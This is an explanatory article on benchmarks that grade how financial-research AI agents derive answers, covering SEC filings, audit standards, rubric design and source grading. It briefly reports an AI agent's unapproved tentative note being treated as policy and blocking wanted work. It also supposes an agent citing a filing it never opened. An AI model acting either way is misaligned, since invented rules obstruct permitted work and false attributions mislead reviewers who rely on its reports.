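# Auditability of financial-research agents: benchmarks that grade how an answer was produced

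## What makes a financial answer auditable

A financial-research agent is an AI system that answers questions about a company or a market by searching public documents for figures, adjusting them and calculating a result, often a single number. People who lend money or buy shares based on that number rarely redo the work, so they depend on somebody being able to check it. An answer is auditable if an analyst who had no part in producing it can trace it back to the documents and judge each step. The derivation is the chain from sources through definitions, assumptions and arithmetic to the answer.

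Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare AI systems. Early finance benchmarks graded only the final answer. Several published in 2025 and 2026 also grade how the answer was derived, and readers need some basic accounting to understand the grading criteria.

### Filings, periods and definitions

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, which publishes them in EDGAR, a free online database. The fullest filing is the annual report, Form 10-K. It contains the income statement, balance sheet and cash-flow statement, the notes that explain them, and management's account of the year. An independent accountant audits the financial statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the filing. The SEC decides what companies must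 disclose and its staff review the filings, but it does not vouch for their accuracy, according to its investor guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*.

Form 10-Q, the quarterly report, is shorter than the annual Form 10-K, and its financial statements are unaudited, according to the SEC's *Using EDGAR to Research Investments*. Companies file it only after the first, second and third fiscal quarters. An analyst who wants figures for the fourth quarter alone has to subtract the nine-month figures from the full-year figures or rely on a press release.

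Between these reports, a company must announce important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Many companies use the form to publish their earnings release, a press release announcing quarterly or annual results. According to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, the figures in the release typically summarize statements that will appear in full later, in the 10-Q or 10-K. The release is the best available source until that filing appears, after which the filing is better.

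Every figure also applies to a particular date or period. Total assets are measured on a single day, while revenue and profit usually cover a fiscal quarter or year. Companies choose when their fiscal year ends, and many do not choose December. Fiscal 2025 may have ended in June 2025, which leaves out half of the calendar year. A company can also change its year-end, and generally files an 8-K when it does. Until February 2021, a 10-K had to include a summary of the past five years. Since the SEC dropped that requirement, anyone who wants a longer series may have to open several filings, which may report different figures for the same period.

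One reason they disagree is restatement. When a company concludes that an error has made its published statements unreliable, it must disclose this on an 8-K. Corrected statements generally follow, though the SEC cautions that they could come much later. One fiscal year can therefore have two revenue figures, each in a genuine filing, and investors may know for months that the first is wrong before the company publishes the second.

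In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report half-yearly on a new Form 10-S, which would require the same types of disclosure as a 10-Q but cover six months (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). The plan was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which a group of professors criticize it. If the SEC adopts the rule, there may be no quarterly filing to support an answer about a company's second quarter.

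Two analysts using the same filing and the same year can still differ over what counts as profit. US companies must present their statements under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), but they may also publish non-GAAP figures. *Practice Pointers on Non-GAAP Financial Measures* reproduces the legal definition, under which a non-GAAP measure excludes amounts included in the most comparable GAAP figure, or includes amounts excluded from it. Common examples are EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) and EBITDA, which also excludes depreciation and amortization, the accounting charges that spread the cost of an asset over its life. "Adjusted" versions make further changes, which each company's management chooses.

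A company that publishes a non-GAAP figure must show how it differs from the nearest GAAP figure. This reconciliation is often the quickest way for a reader to find out what management removed. Some removals can mislead, and SEC staff give the example of a performance measure that excludes normal, recurring cash operating expenses, in guidance that appears in Deloitte's *Appendix G — Compliance and Disclosure Interpretations — Non-GAAP Financial Measures*.

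### Five choices that a second analyst must be able to check

A financial answer is useful in a decision only if another analyst can audit its source, period, accounting definition, assumptions and calculation. This list comes from *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with questions written by finance professionals.

A source is a specific version of a specific document, so "the annual report" is too vague if the company later restated it. A period needs dates. The definition specifies whether "profit" is the GAAP figure, management's adjusted figure or one the analyst has built. Assumptions supply what the documents do not, such as next year's growth rate. The calculation includes the formula, the units and the rounding. These categories can overlap. For example, the view that shares paid to employees are not a real cost could count as a definition or an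 assumption, but the choice matters little to a reviewer as long as the view is stated somewhere.

Harrow Tools, an invented company, ends its fiscal year on June 30. In March 2026, a client asks two analysts, Ruiz and Bell, for the company's GAAP operating margin in fiscal 2025. Operating margin is operating income (profit from the business itself, before interest and tax) as a share of revenue. Both analysts reply "12.0%".

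| | Ruiz | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 10-K for fiscal 2025 | Four quarterly earnings releases |
| Period | July 1, 2024 to June 30, 2025 | January 1 to December 31, 2025 |
| Definition | GAAP operating income | Management's adjusted operating income, which leaves out $11 million of stock-based pay |
| Assumptions | The figures stand as filed, since no later 8-K withdraws them | Fiscal 2025 is the same as calendar 2025 |
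| Calculation | $60 million ÷ $500 million = 12.0% | $66 million ÷ $550 million = 12.0% |

Bell divides correctly and uses genuine figures, but they cover the wrong twelve months and rely on a definition that makes the margin look higher. The two mistakes happen to cancel out, so Bell still reaches the correct GAAP operating margin for calendar 2025, which is 10.0% ($55 million of operating income on $550 million of revenue). However, Bell's working hides the decline in Harrow's profitability, and if the client later asks for a forecast, Bell will base it on the wrong figures.

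A grader who sees only "12.0%" cannot tell Ruiz from Bell. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial search, reports that 17.48% of the attempts that reached a correct answer lacked a complete, verifiable chain of evidence. An incomplete chain is a milder fault than Bell's, since the missing work may have been sound, and people disagree about how much it should lower a correct answer's score. Still, a reviewer could not have signed off on those answers without redoing part of the research.

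### What auditors and analysts must already write down

Auditors have had written rules for years on what their records must show. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies, and its *AS 1215* covers working papers. The main test is whether the papers contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what procedures the team carried out, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An "experienced" auditor has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues. An amended version of the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026, but the wording of this test is unchanged.

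Some of the rules could almost serve as a specification for an agent's log. Auditors who inspect documents must identify them closely enough for someone else to find them again. For a sample of sales invoices, that can mean naming the journal they came from, the invoice at which the count started and the interval between picks. If auditors find information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter, they must keep it in the file. If the file later proves insufficient, an oral explanation alone does not establish that the work was done. The team has at most 14 days after the release of the audit report to assemble the final file. After that, nobody may delete anything from it, and anyone who adds something must record the date, their name and the reason. The retention period is seven years.

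AS 1215 binds auditors, but financial-research agents mostly do the work of investment analysts. The nearest equivalent for analysts comes from the CFA Institute, which awards the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification and whose standards bind its members and exam candidates. Its *Standard V(A) Diligence and Reasonable Basis* (2024) requires them to have a reasonable and adequate basis for any analysis or recommendation. They must make reasonable inquiries into the source and accuracy of all their data, understand the assumptions and limitations of the models they use, and make reasonable efforts to test the output of "preprogrammed analytical tools" before relying on them. The CFA Institute wrote the testing rule with quantitative models in mind, but an agent that reads filings and returns a number looks much like such a tool.

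In the worked cases that accompany the standard, the CFA Institute judges mainly how people worked, with little regard for the outcome. In one case, an adviser studies a hedge fund's record, managers, fees and risks before recommending it to a client with an appetite for risk. The adviser has not violated the standard, even though the fund loses 60% of its value in six months. In another, a head of corporate finance who is short of time prices several share offerings by company size and plans to justify the prices later. This is a violation regardless of how the shares perform. In a third, a securities firm validates each component of a derivatives strategy separately but sells the strategy to a client without testing the components together. In extreme markets they work against one another and the strategy collapses, which suggests that grading a derivation one step at a time can miss problems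 in how the steps combine.

The CFA Institute's *Standard V(C) Record Retention* (2024) requires members to keep records that support the scope of their research and the reasons for their conclusions, including the parameters of a computer model as well as its output. Members must also keep records of reviews that led to no change in a position. Where neither a regulator nor the firm sets a retention period, the CFA Institute recommends at least seven years. Analysts who move to a new firm must recreate any unavailable supporting records before they can use their old research reports.

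These duties are harder to meet than to write down, especially when software does part of the work. *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026), an article on a CFA Institute blog, describes one team's attempt. The team kept evidence from filings separate from calculations, tied the calculations to defined rules, and labeled investment judgment as judgment. It asked the same questions about every company, in the same order. After one quarterly cycle and roughly twenty companies, Lozovoy concluded that this separation was necessary but not sufficient.

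In the article's first example, an AI agent wrote two sentences as a tentative note, which ended up in the records that governed the process. No one on the team had approved them, and they were not labeled as provisional. Later agents treated them as settled policy, and this supposed rule eventually blocked a piece of work that Lozovoy wanted. The team also had to track which source governed, whether an action had actually happened, and whether unfinished work still looked unfinished. Lozovoy calls the experience modest, and one small trial cannot show how common such failures are. It does point to something the five choices leave out, which is whether anyone agreed to a statement. A reviewer needs to know this even after tracing an assumption to its origin.

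### Agents, traces and graders

An agent in this sense is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads the question and the record of earlier steps, then either calls a tool, such as a web search, or submits its answer. After a tool call, it receives the output and repeats the process. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, the instructions and the limit on steps. Wang and colleagues, for example, allow each model 50 steps and provide separate tools for searching the web, searching SEC filings, opening a chosen page and running Python code in a sandbox. A model may do better in one harness than in another, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

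The trace is the visible record of a run. It consists of the tool calls and their outputs, the calculations, any text the model produces along the way, and the submitted answer. It is the closest thing an agent leaves to an auditor's working papers, but auditors organize their papers for a reader, while a trace is largely a by-product and full of abandoned searches. A trace can also show that the agent opened the right 10-K without showing that the number in the answer came from it.

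Benchmark designers mark such material with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that often carry points. For Harrow Tools, one criterion might be "uses revenue for the year ended June 30, 2025", which Ruiz would meet and Bell would not. A large benchmark requires many thousands of these decisions, and designers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that checks the response against each criterion. Outcome grading means marking only the submitted answer, while process grading means marking the steps that led to it.

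### The first finance tests marked the answer

FinQA, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, is one of several datasets that test arithmetic over the tables and text of earnings reports and filings. Wang and colleagues note that datasets of this kind expect a number, a span of text or a short program as the answer. A program shows part of the derivation, so even these early tests could capture some of how an answer was produced. But the page comes with the question, so whoever selected the page had already chosen the source and largely determined the period.

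FinanceBench, by Islam and colleagues, followed in 2023. It tests models with questions about public companies' filings, and Wang and colleagues class it as a test of single-fact lookup. It has no agent harness or rubric.

Unlike benchmarks that supply the documents, FinSearchComp, from 2025, requires an agent to search for its own. Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *FINSEARCHCOMP*, worked with 70 finance experts on its 635 questions. Some concern prices that change daily. Others require one fact from an old report, such as Starbucks's total assets on September 27, 2020. The hardest cover long periods, such as which month between January 2010 and April 2025 had the largest rise in the S&P 500 (April 2020, at 12.68%). An LLM judge scores each answer 1 or 0, allowing for small numerical differences. People who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with about 95% of them, though agreement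 was lowest on live prices, at about 91.5%.

In tests in August 2025, Grok 4 with web access scored 68.9% on the global questions, the highest of any product but 6.1 points below finance experts who had search tools. The ranking is now out of date because much stronger models have replaced the ones it covers. The benchmark has stayed in use, at least at ByteDance, which made it and includes it among the evaluations in its *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026).

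A mark of 1 or 0 is fair only if each question has one right answer, so Hu and colleagues left out measures that institutions calculate inconsistently, such as forward-adjusted share prices. In the remaining questions, they stated which definition applied, fixed reference dates, accepted ranges of values and, where possible, avoided figures prone to later revision. These precautions make the mark dependable, but they also mean that the agent no longer makes some of the choices a reviewer would most want to check.

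The same researchers examined the failures and found outdated or wrongly dated evidence, sums that mixed currencies or units, and figures that didn't match a company's reporting calendar. Some agents found a valid source but copied the opening price instead of the closing one. These are all faults in the derivation, but the score shows each only as a zero. Sometimes it may not show them at all, because an agent that makes two such mistakes and still lands within the tolerance, as Bell did with Harrow Tools, scores 1.

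## How a derivation is turned into a marking checklist

A rubric would catch Bell's mistakes on Harrow Tools if someone had first written down what a correct derivation contains. Wang and colleagues explain in detail how they did this for BigFinanceBench, which they built between September 2025 and March 2026 at Rogo, a company that sells AI research software to banks and investment firms. Fifty-two finance professionals, mostly current and former investment bankers and private-equity investors, wrote 928 questions with answers and rubrics, and a panel of 12 reviewers checked them. The rubrics contain 15,656 criteria worth a total of 36,241 points.

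The median question is 281 characters long, and the median reference answer is nine characters. The rubrics cover the steps between the question and the answer. The median rubric has 13 criteria, and the longest has 192.

### Getting a question admitted

Each question had to be challenging and objective. To show that a question was challenging, its writer tested it on Rogo's own research agent and on other leading systems (Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini). The question qualified only if Rogo's agent and at least one of the others answered incorrectly, and the writer recorded how they failed.

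Reviewers then considered why the question was hard. They accepted difficulty that came from expertise or a long chain of reasoning, as in recalculating the ratio of Ford's total value to its operating profit after removing Ford Credit, its lending arm. They rejected what Wang and colleagues call "stacked simplicity", where a question repeats one easy lookup across many companies or years and a model fails by getting one of them wrong. Writers also could not reuse an old question with a new company name.

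Questions had to meet three rules to count as objective. Any finance expert who used a legitimate method had to reach the same final figure, which ruled out questions of opinion. The question had to name a point in time, without phrases such as "the latest quarter", so that the answer would not change a few months later. Finally, a grader had to be able to mark the answer right or wrong, which in practice meant an amount of money, a multiple, a percentage or a number of basis points, with the units and rounding stated in the question. Writers also had to state any non-obvious assumptions, which, as in FinSearchComp, leaves the agent fewer choices to make.

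The writers did not always keep to these rules. One question, about the software company Dayforce, refers to "last year", and its rubric gives two points to agents that work out which year this means. Another asks for the simple average, over five quarters, of the share of capital spending that the restaurant company Texas Roadhouse put into its Bubba's 33 chain. Averaging the five quarterly shares gives 11.8%, while dividing the five-quarter totals gives 11.4%. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that writes rubrics automatically, treats the first method as the direct reading. Most analysts would probably agree, though largely because the question includes the word "simple".

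### Five rules for a criterion

The writer first worked out the reference answer as a practicing analyst would, rounding only the final figure, and then broke the derivation into criteria following five rules. In the table below, the AMD wordings and "uses the above calculation" come from Wang and colleagues, and the other examples use Harrow Tools.

| Rule | Good criterion | Bad criterion |
|---|---|---|
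| Binary: the only possible marks are yes and no | Gives GAAP operating income for fiscal 2025 as $60 million | Shows a good grasp of Harrow's profitability |
| Precise: it states the exact value and period | "Share count of 1,622,843,689 as of AMD's Q2'25 reporting" | "Share count from the latest filing" |
| Atomic: it covers one thing | Gives revenue for the year ended June 30, 2025 as $500 million | Finds operating income and revenue and divides them correctly |
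| Self-contained: a grader can apply it without reading the other criteria | Calculates fiscal 2025 operating margin as operating income divided by revenue | "Uses the above calculation" |
| Weighted: it carries 1 to 10 points, and the final answer has a meaningful share of the total | Gives the operating margin as 12.0% (10 points, against 1 for revenue) | Gives the operating margin as 12.0% (1 point, the same as for revenue) |

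The first two rules leave the grader little to interpret. The writers were precise about values and dates but usually not about documents, because they named a source only where citing it was part of the correct answer. Where an intermediate value had endless decimals, the writers set a margin of error and checked that any value within it still led to the correct final figure.

Atomic criteria make a rubric long, but they can show where a calculation went wrong. The Texas Roadhouse rubric has 16 criteria, and Lee and colleagues' software produced a version with three. When the researchers showed both to three analysts without saying which was which, two preferred the short version. The third chose the long one because the short one "can't show which quarter went wrong". That objection is reasonable if the purpose is to find the mistake, though a client who only wants the percentage may care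 less.

### Ninety-five experts out of a hundred

A checklist based on one derivation can penalize an equally valid one. To find revenue for the last twelve months, one analyst might add up four quarters. Another might take revenue for the last full year, add revenue for the current year to date, and subtract revenue for the same period a year earlier. Both get the same total, but if the checklist has a criterion for the year-to-date figure, the first analyst would lose points for omitting a step their method doesn't need.

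For such cases, Wang and colleagues told their writers to include a step in the rubric only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belongs in any perfect answer, whichever legitimate method the expert used. They call the figure a heuristic, and writers and reviewers had to estimate the agreement themselves. The researchers did not poll 100 experts or test whether the finished criteria meet the threshold.

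### One question from start to finish

Udemy sells online courses, and its Udemy Business arm sells subscriptions to employers. In the third quarter of 2025, Udemy Business had $527.2 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force. Its net dollar retention rate was 93% overall and 97% among large customers. This rate is the share of last year's ARR that the same customers still pay for, after upgrades, downgrades and cancellations.

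The question asks how much ARR would grow by the third quarter of 2026 if retention across the whole business matched the large-customer rate and new customers added "a constant $25M". The word "constant" could suggest $25 million every quarter, but the reference answer treats it as the total for the year:

- ARR kept from existing customers: 527.2 × 0.97 = 511.38
- ARR after adding new customers: 511.38 + 25 = 536.38
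- Increase: 536.38 − 527.2 = 9.18
- Growth: 9.18 ÷ 527.2 = 1.74%

All amounts are in millions of dollars. The rubric has nine criteria worth 32 points in total, and the paper includes a run by Claude Opus 4.7 that earned all 32. The paper prints the rubric twice, with 1 point for the $9.18 million increase in one place and 3 in the other. The weights below use 3 because only that version adds up to the stated 32.

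| Criterion | Points | What earned them in the published run |
|---|---|---|
| ARR in Q3 2025 is $527.20 million | 1 | The agent opened the earnings release attached to Udemy's 8-K |
| The large-customer retention rate is 97% | 3 | A web search returned it in a snippet, and the earnings release later confirmed it |
| Retained ARR is Q3 2025 ARR times the large-customer rate | 2 | The agent ran the calculation in Python |
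| Retained ARR is $511.38 million | 5 | The agent wrote the figure in its submitted answer |
| New customers add $25 million | 1 | The agent entered it in the Python calculation |
| Q3 2026 ARR is retained ARR plus new-customer ARR | 2 | The Python calculation |
| Q3 2026 ARR is $536.38 million | 5 | The Python output |
| ARR grows by $9.18 million | 3 | The Python output |
| ARR grows by 1.74% | 10 | The Python output |

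The agent made eleven tool calls, including the one that submitted the answer. It used nine of them to find the two retrieved figures, searching the SEC database and the web, failing twice to load Udemy's own pages, and then working through the SEC's filing directory until it reached the release. Those nine calls earned 4 points, while the single Python call earned 23. The last 5 points came from writing out the $511.38 million figure, which the Python call had used but not printed. An agent that submitted only "1.74%" after the same calculation might have lost those 5 points. A reviewer would probably support that deduction, since the figure is useful for checking the rest.

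The two retrieved figures carry little weight themselves, but an agent that gets either one wrong also loses points on later criteria that depend on it. Suppose an agent's only mistake is to use 93%, the overall retention rate. It finds that ARR falls by 2.26%. It misses the criterion for the retention rate and every later criterion that contains a dollar result or the growth rate, so it keeps at most 6 of the 32 points. Another agent's only mistake is to divide the $9.18 million by the 2026 figure instead of the 2025 one, which gives 1.71%. It keeps 22 points.

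An agent therefore loses credit at the step where it fails and often at every later step, so Rogo's statement that a model loses credit "at the specific step where it failed" understates the penalty a little. Human examiners commonly give carry-forward credit for a later step done correctly from an earlier wrong figure. One of the analysts in Lee and colleagues' comparison noted that neither the expert rubrics nor the generated ones do this. The rule about precise values makes it difficult, because an answer of $515.30 million cannot meet a criterion that specifies $536.38 million. The two formula criteria reduce the loss slightly, since an agent can state the right formula with the wrong number in it, but they are worth only 2 points each.

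### The second expert

Each finished item went to a reviewer who had not written it. The reviewer repeated the calculation independently to test the reference answer, then checked the rounding tolerances and whether the rubric followed the five rules. The reviewer sent comments to the writer, who revised and resubmitted the item until both agreed. One reviewer handled more than a quarter of the dataset, so that person's habits probably had a marked effect on it.

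The logs for 748 of the 928 items (81%) contain substantive comments or edits by the reviewer. The rest contain only remarks such as "looks good". Wang and colleagues regard 81% as a minimum, because the log keeps only the final state of each discussion and people often replaced a long exchange with a brief approval. Early comments were mostly about how to construct a rubric, and later ones were about accounting, weights and method. The figure is good evidence that reviewers did more than give formal approval, but it does not show how many mistakes remained.

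Rogo has released 50 of the questions with their rubrics, and Lee and colleagues showed 15 of these to their analysts. One is about restaurant-level profit at Shake Shack, the burger chain. This measure excludes head-office costs and the cost of opening new restaurants, but the rubric wrongly treats changes in these costs as affecting it. Lee and colleagues confirmed the error against the company's 10-K.

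A second item requires calculating the debt of QVC, the television shopping company, as a multiple of its last twelve months' earnings. Earnings are measured by adjusted OIBDA, the company's own version of operating income before depreciation and amortization. The rubric correctly calculates this as $576 million + $1,103 million − $791 million = $888 million, but two later criteria divide by $880 million. Dividing the $6,615 million of debt by 880 gives 7.52, while the next criterion requires 7.45, which comes from dividing by 888. A grader who read the two faulty criteria literally would withhold 4 of the 36 points from a perfect response.

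Two flawed items in 15 are too few to estimate an error rate across all 928 questions. Lee and colleagues also had a reason to look for faults, because they were comparing expert rubrics with the output of their own software. But anyone can confirm the QVC error with a calculator, and both the writer and the reviewer missed it. Outsiders cannot check most of the benchmark the same way because 878 of the questions remain private.

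### Questions that models had already failed

Because of BigFinanceBench's admission test, a score of 60% does not mean that an agent would get 40% of a bank's routine work wrong. Writers discarded questions that the tested systems answered correctly, and reviewers removed those that were hard only because they were repetitive. Ordinary research includes many questions of both kinds. Lozovoy's team, for instance, asked the same questions about every company.

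Wang and colleagues accept this. They describe the benchmark as a frontier test covering realistic kinds of work, not a census weighted by how often analysts do each kind. Its difficulty is also relative to the systems of late 2025 and early 2026. By August 3, 2026, the leading model on the public leaderboard was earning 67.1% of rubric credit, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide by the vendor AllMind.

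Choosing questions that models fail can also select questions whose reference answers are wrong, because a model that answers one correctly is marked as failing. The test cannot distinguish these questions from hard ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect in image recognition using ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that people have since relabeled. About 11.1% of the original labels in its validation set were wrong, but the share rose to 28% among images that one common model misclassified and 61% among images that all 66 models in a group misclassified.

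The same thing could happen in finance. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong reference answer. If the models fail all 50 and 40% of the 950 sound questions (380), the failure test keeps 430 questions. Nearly 12% of those have a wrong reference answer, up from 5% of the drafts.

Humanity's Last Exam, another hard text benchmark, also admitted expert-written questions because models failed them, which may have let in questions with wrong reference answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from that benchmark, 16 of which had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Nobody ran the same review on questions that had not gone through a failure test, so the test may not be the cause.

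BigFinanceBench has a better defense than many such datasets because a second expert recalculated each answer after the models had failed the question. Guo's results offer some support for human checks at that stage. People picked out clear pictures for ImageNet-A, another set of images that a model had failed, and about 10% of its labels were wrong, roughly the same as in ImageNet. Other features of that dataset may explain part of the result. Settling the matter for finance would require comparing the error rate that reviewers found in the drafts with the rate that remains in the finished questions, and Wang and colleagues publish neither.

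### Labels taken from the first verb

To study where agents go wrong, Wang and colleagues sorted the criteria into three stages of an analyst's work. Retrieval is finding a value, Definition is stating a formula or method, and Calculation is doing the arithmetic. A short program assigned these labels after the criteria were written, although Rogo's description of every criterion as "tagged" with its stage might suggest that the experts did so. The program uses the first verb of each criterion, assigning "identifies" and "records" to Retrieval, "defines" and "assumes" to Definition, and "calculates" and "adds" to Calculation. It ignores an opening adverb such as "correctly" and recognizes common misspellings, including "idenfities".

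By this method, Retrieval accounts for 47.9% of the criteria but only 29.5% of the points. Calculation accounts for 63.2% of the points and Definition for 5.8%. A small remainder fits none of the three categories. Wang and colleagues classified the criteria with a program rather than a language model because the writers used formulaic wording, and because anyone can check a verb rule line by line and get the same labels every time.

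The rule is easy to check, but it misclassifies some criteria in the Udemy rubric. Two of the nine criteria state a formula, which is how the researchers describe Definition, but both count as Calculation because they begin with "calculates". The criterion for the $25 million counts as Retrieval because it begins with "identifies", although the agent only had to read the figure in the question. As a result, the rubric has 5 points for Retrieval, 27 for Calculation and none for Definition.

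A more serious example is in the QVC rubric, which gives five points to a response that "correctly identifies" adjusted OIBDA as the right earnings measure. Choosing a measure is clearly a matter of accounting definition, but the verb puts the item under Retrieval. The 5.8% for Definition is therefore probably too low. Similarly, an agent that loses points in Calculation may have chosen the wrong formula.

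### Sound methods that lose points

The Udemy question has a shorter solution than the one in its rubric. If retention is 97%, ARR from existing customers falls by 3% of $527.2 million, or $15.82 million. New customers add $25 million, so the net increase is $9.18 million, or 1.74%. An analyst who worked this way would not need to calculate the rubric's intermediate figures of $511.38 million and $536.38 million, and a strict grader would withhold 14 of the 32 points. The question can also be read as asking for the level of ARR in 2026, which would justify 5 of those points. The other 9 reward using the rubric's method, even though both methods give the same answer.

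Probably fewer than 95 experts in 100 would insist on those steps. The same doubt applies to the QVC rubric, which gives points for starting from the full-year figure and adjusting it with two nine-month figures. An analyst who added four quarters instead could lose 5 of the 36 points. Wang and colleagues themselves use a twelve-month total as an example of a calculation with several valid methods, yet this rubric covers only one of them.

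Lee and colleagues try to solve this with software that looks for places where a question allows more than one accepted convention. Where the evidence supports several, the rubric lists a correct value for each, and a response passes if it matches the value for the convention it uses and does not mix conventions. This helps more when conventions produce different answers than when two methods reach the same answer through different steps. Their own QVC rubric also scores the full-year method, and the four criteria that depend on that method carry 30 of the rubric's 100 points, a larger share than in the expert version.

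A rubric that scored only the final figure would treat all valid methods equally, but it could not distinguish Ruiz from Bell. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any finite list of steps involves some subjectivity, and they recommend treating a rubric score as a high-resolution measurement, not as literal truth. A reviewer who sees a low score on a correct answer therefore has reason to read the trace, since the agent may have left out a step or found a shorter method.

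## Grading the choice of sources

An agent can meet the criterion "gives revenue for the year ended June 30, 2025 as $500 million" with a number from Harrow's 10-K, a stock-data website or its own training data. The number looks the same in each case, so designers who care about the source have to grade it separately. They need to check whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is the page an analyst should have used.

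A citation can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. A working link to a company's 10-K may lead to a filing that never mentions the figure, while a social media post may state the figure exactly but be a poor source for it. Short-answer benchmarks mostly grade the choice of source, if they grade sources at all. Long-report benchmarks mostly grade whether the source supports the claim, because nobody can list in advance the right source for every claim an agent might make.

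### From a registry to a marked source

*FinFIRST*, a September 2026 benchmark with 123 tasks and 701 criteria, starts from a registry of 138 financial sources. Finance experts recorded what each source is, how to access it, its level of authority, and the companies, measures, tasks and regions it suits. The registry covers regulators, exchanges, company filings, commercial databases and the financial press. Statutory, official and first-party sources rank highest. An established secondary source is acceptable if it suits the task and other evidence can corroborate it.

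The registry helps experts find sources, but the right source depends on the question. A company's filing is the best evidence of its own revenue but weak evidence of the size of its market, so a question about Meta's share of US social media advertising has one criterion for Meta's disclosures and another for an industry report.

An expert therefore assembles a reference package for each question. It contains the answer, the inputs, the calculation and the exact location of the evidence, by filing, section, page, table or data series. It also lists acceptable alternative sources, equivalent definitions and numerical tolerances. For time-sensitive questions, the expert adds the cutoff date, the filing date, the access date and the version of the evidence. A package for Harrow's revenue might specify the income statement in the fiscal 2025 10-K as first filed, with the matching earnings release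 as an alternative.

A second expert then answers the question from scratch, including finding the documents again. If the two disagree, the team works out whether the cause is the source, the version, the period or something else, and follows the strongest evidence rather than the majority. Only 9.78% of candidate questions passed the full review, which implies that the experts started with about 1,260.

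Source-verification criteria account for 2,085 of the benchmark's 12,300 points, or 17%. They test whether the evidence is authoritative, relevant to the task, and valid for the required date and version. Reviewers must also remove any source requirement not stated in the question. This rule is awkward because 75.6% of the questions specify no source. Presumably, those questions call for good evidence in general, and any source in the package is acceptable. Fair grading then depends on how many alternatives the expert thought of, and an agent that finds an equally good document outside the list could lose points.

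The LLM judge receives the question, the criteria and the agent's final response, but not the cited pages. It marks whether the response identifies an acceptable source. If the response names a document from the package, the judge has less need to open it, because an expert has already confirmed that the document exists and contains the figure. But an agent could read a number in a search snippet, attribute it to a 10-K that it never opened, and still receive the points. *FinFIRST* treats snippets as navigation aids and not as evidence, but the judge cannot enforce this distinction without seeing the search.

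### Right figures, missing sources

Of the 15 models the team tested, Claude Opus 5 earned the largest share of the source points (89.59%), just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (88.68%). Gemini 3.7 Flash earned 66.62%, and MiniMax-M3 came last with 62.97%. MiniMax-M3 was almost as weak at finding the figures (65.51%), but Gemini 3.7 Flash earned 81.19% of the points for figures. Gemini therefore often gave the right figure without an acceptable source. It may have relied on poorer sources or failed to name good ones, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

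Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin, a finance model from the lab that made the benchmark, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 82.45% for sources and 78.43% for figures. Sourcing is evidently a partly separate skill from finding numbers.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 nearly tie overall, with 80.61% and 80.83% of the weighted points, but GLM-5.3 leads on sources by 78.56% to 70.70%. That lead adds about 1.3 points to its total, which Kimi K3 offsets by finding slightly more of the figures (1.0 point) and calculating slightly better (0.5). A bank that must document its research might prefer GLM-5.3, but it could not see this advantage from the totals alone. Each model had only one scored run, so chance may explain part of the eight-point gap on sources. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

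### Leaving the document unmarked

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in BigFinanceBench. Their writers recorded the documents they expected an agent to need, but the criteria generally do not mention them. One argument for this is that an agent that reports AMD's share count as exactly 1,622,843,689 has almost certainly reached the filing or an accurate copy of it. Leaving the documents out also means that writers don't have to list every acceptable alternative.

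In the published Udemy run, an agent that stopped at the search snippet and never opened the earnings release would still have earned the three points for the retention rate. A few criteria do reward the search itself. For example, the Dayforce rubric gives credit for concluding that more searching is needed to learn what a $120.0 million amortization figure includes.

Wang and colleagues could still compare results by type of filing because the question writers had recorded the expected documents. Each of the five best models scored six to nine points lower on questions that need an 8-K than on questions that need a 10-K. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 51% on 8-K questions and 58% on 10-K questions. They suggest this is because 8-Ks have a less standard structure. The comparison shows which questions agents do worse on, but not which documents they relied on.

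### Three cases that separate the approaches

If an agent takes Harrow's $500 million from a website that republishes company data, it gets full credit under BigFinanceBench's usual rule. Under *FinFIRST*'s rule, it earns the points for the figure but not those for the source, unless the expert listed the site as an alternative. The source matters even when the number is right, because a data site may rearrange company figures to fit its own categories, and a reviewer who cannot see whether it did has to check the 10-K anyway.

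Suppose Harrow restates its accounts, and the agent uses the original 10-K. If revenue changed to $490 million and the reference answer reflects this, the agent's answer fails on both benchmarks because the value is wrong. The benchmarks differ if the restatement changed inventory but not revenue. The agent then reports the right revenue from a superseded filing, and only a criterion that specifies the version can mark it down. Conversely, if Harrow restates after the expert has finished the package, an agent that finds the new figure loses points until somebody updates the question, because the judge must treat the facts in the rubric as authoritative. Recording the version of the filing at least makes the cause easy to find.

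Harrow's sources might also conflict, with its earnings release giving revenue as $500 million and its 10-K giving $503 million. *FinFIRST*'s experts would settle the conflict in advance and record the result. An agent that opened only the 10-K would then score the same as one that found both figures, compared them and explained its choice. *BigFinanceBench* would also give both agents the same score, because both reach the expected value. Auditors, by contrast, must keep contradictory information on significant matters in their files. A benchmark writer could add a criterion such as "notes that the earnings release gives a different figure", but only after spotting the conflict, and in *FinFIRST* only if the question called for it.

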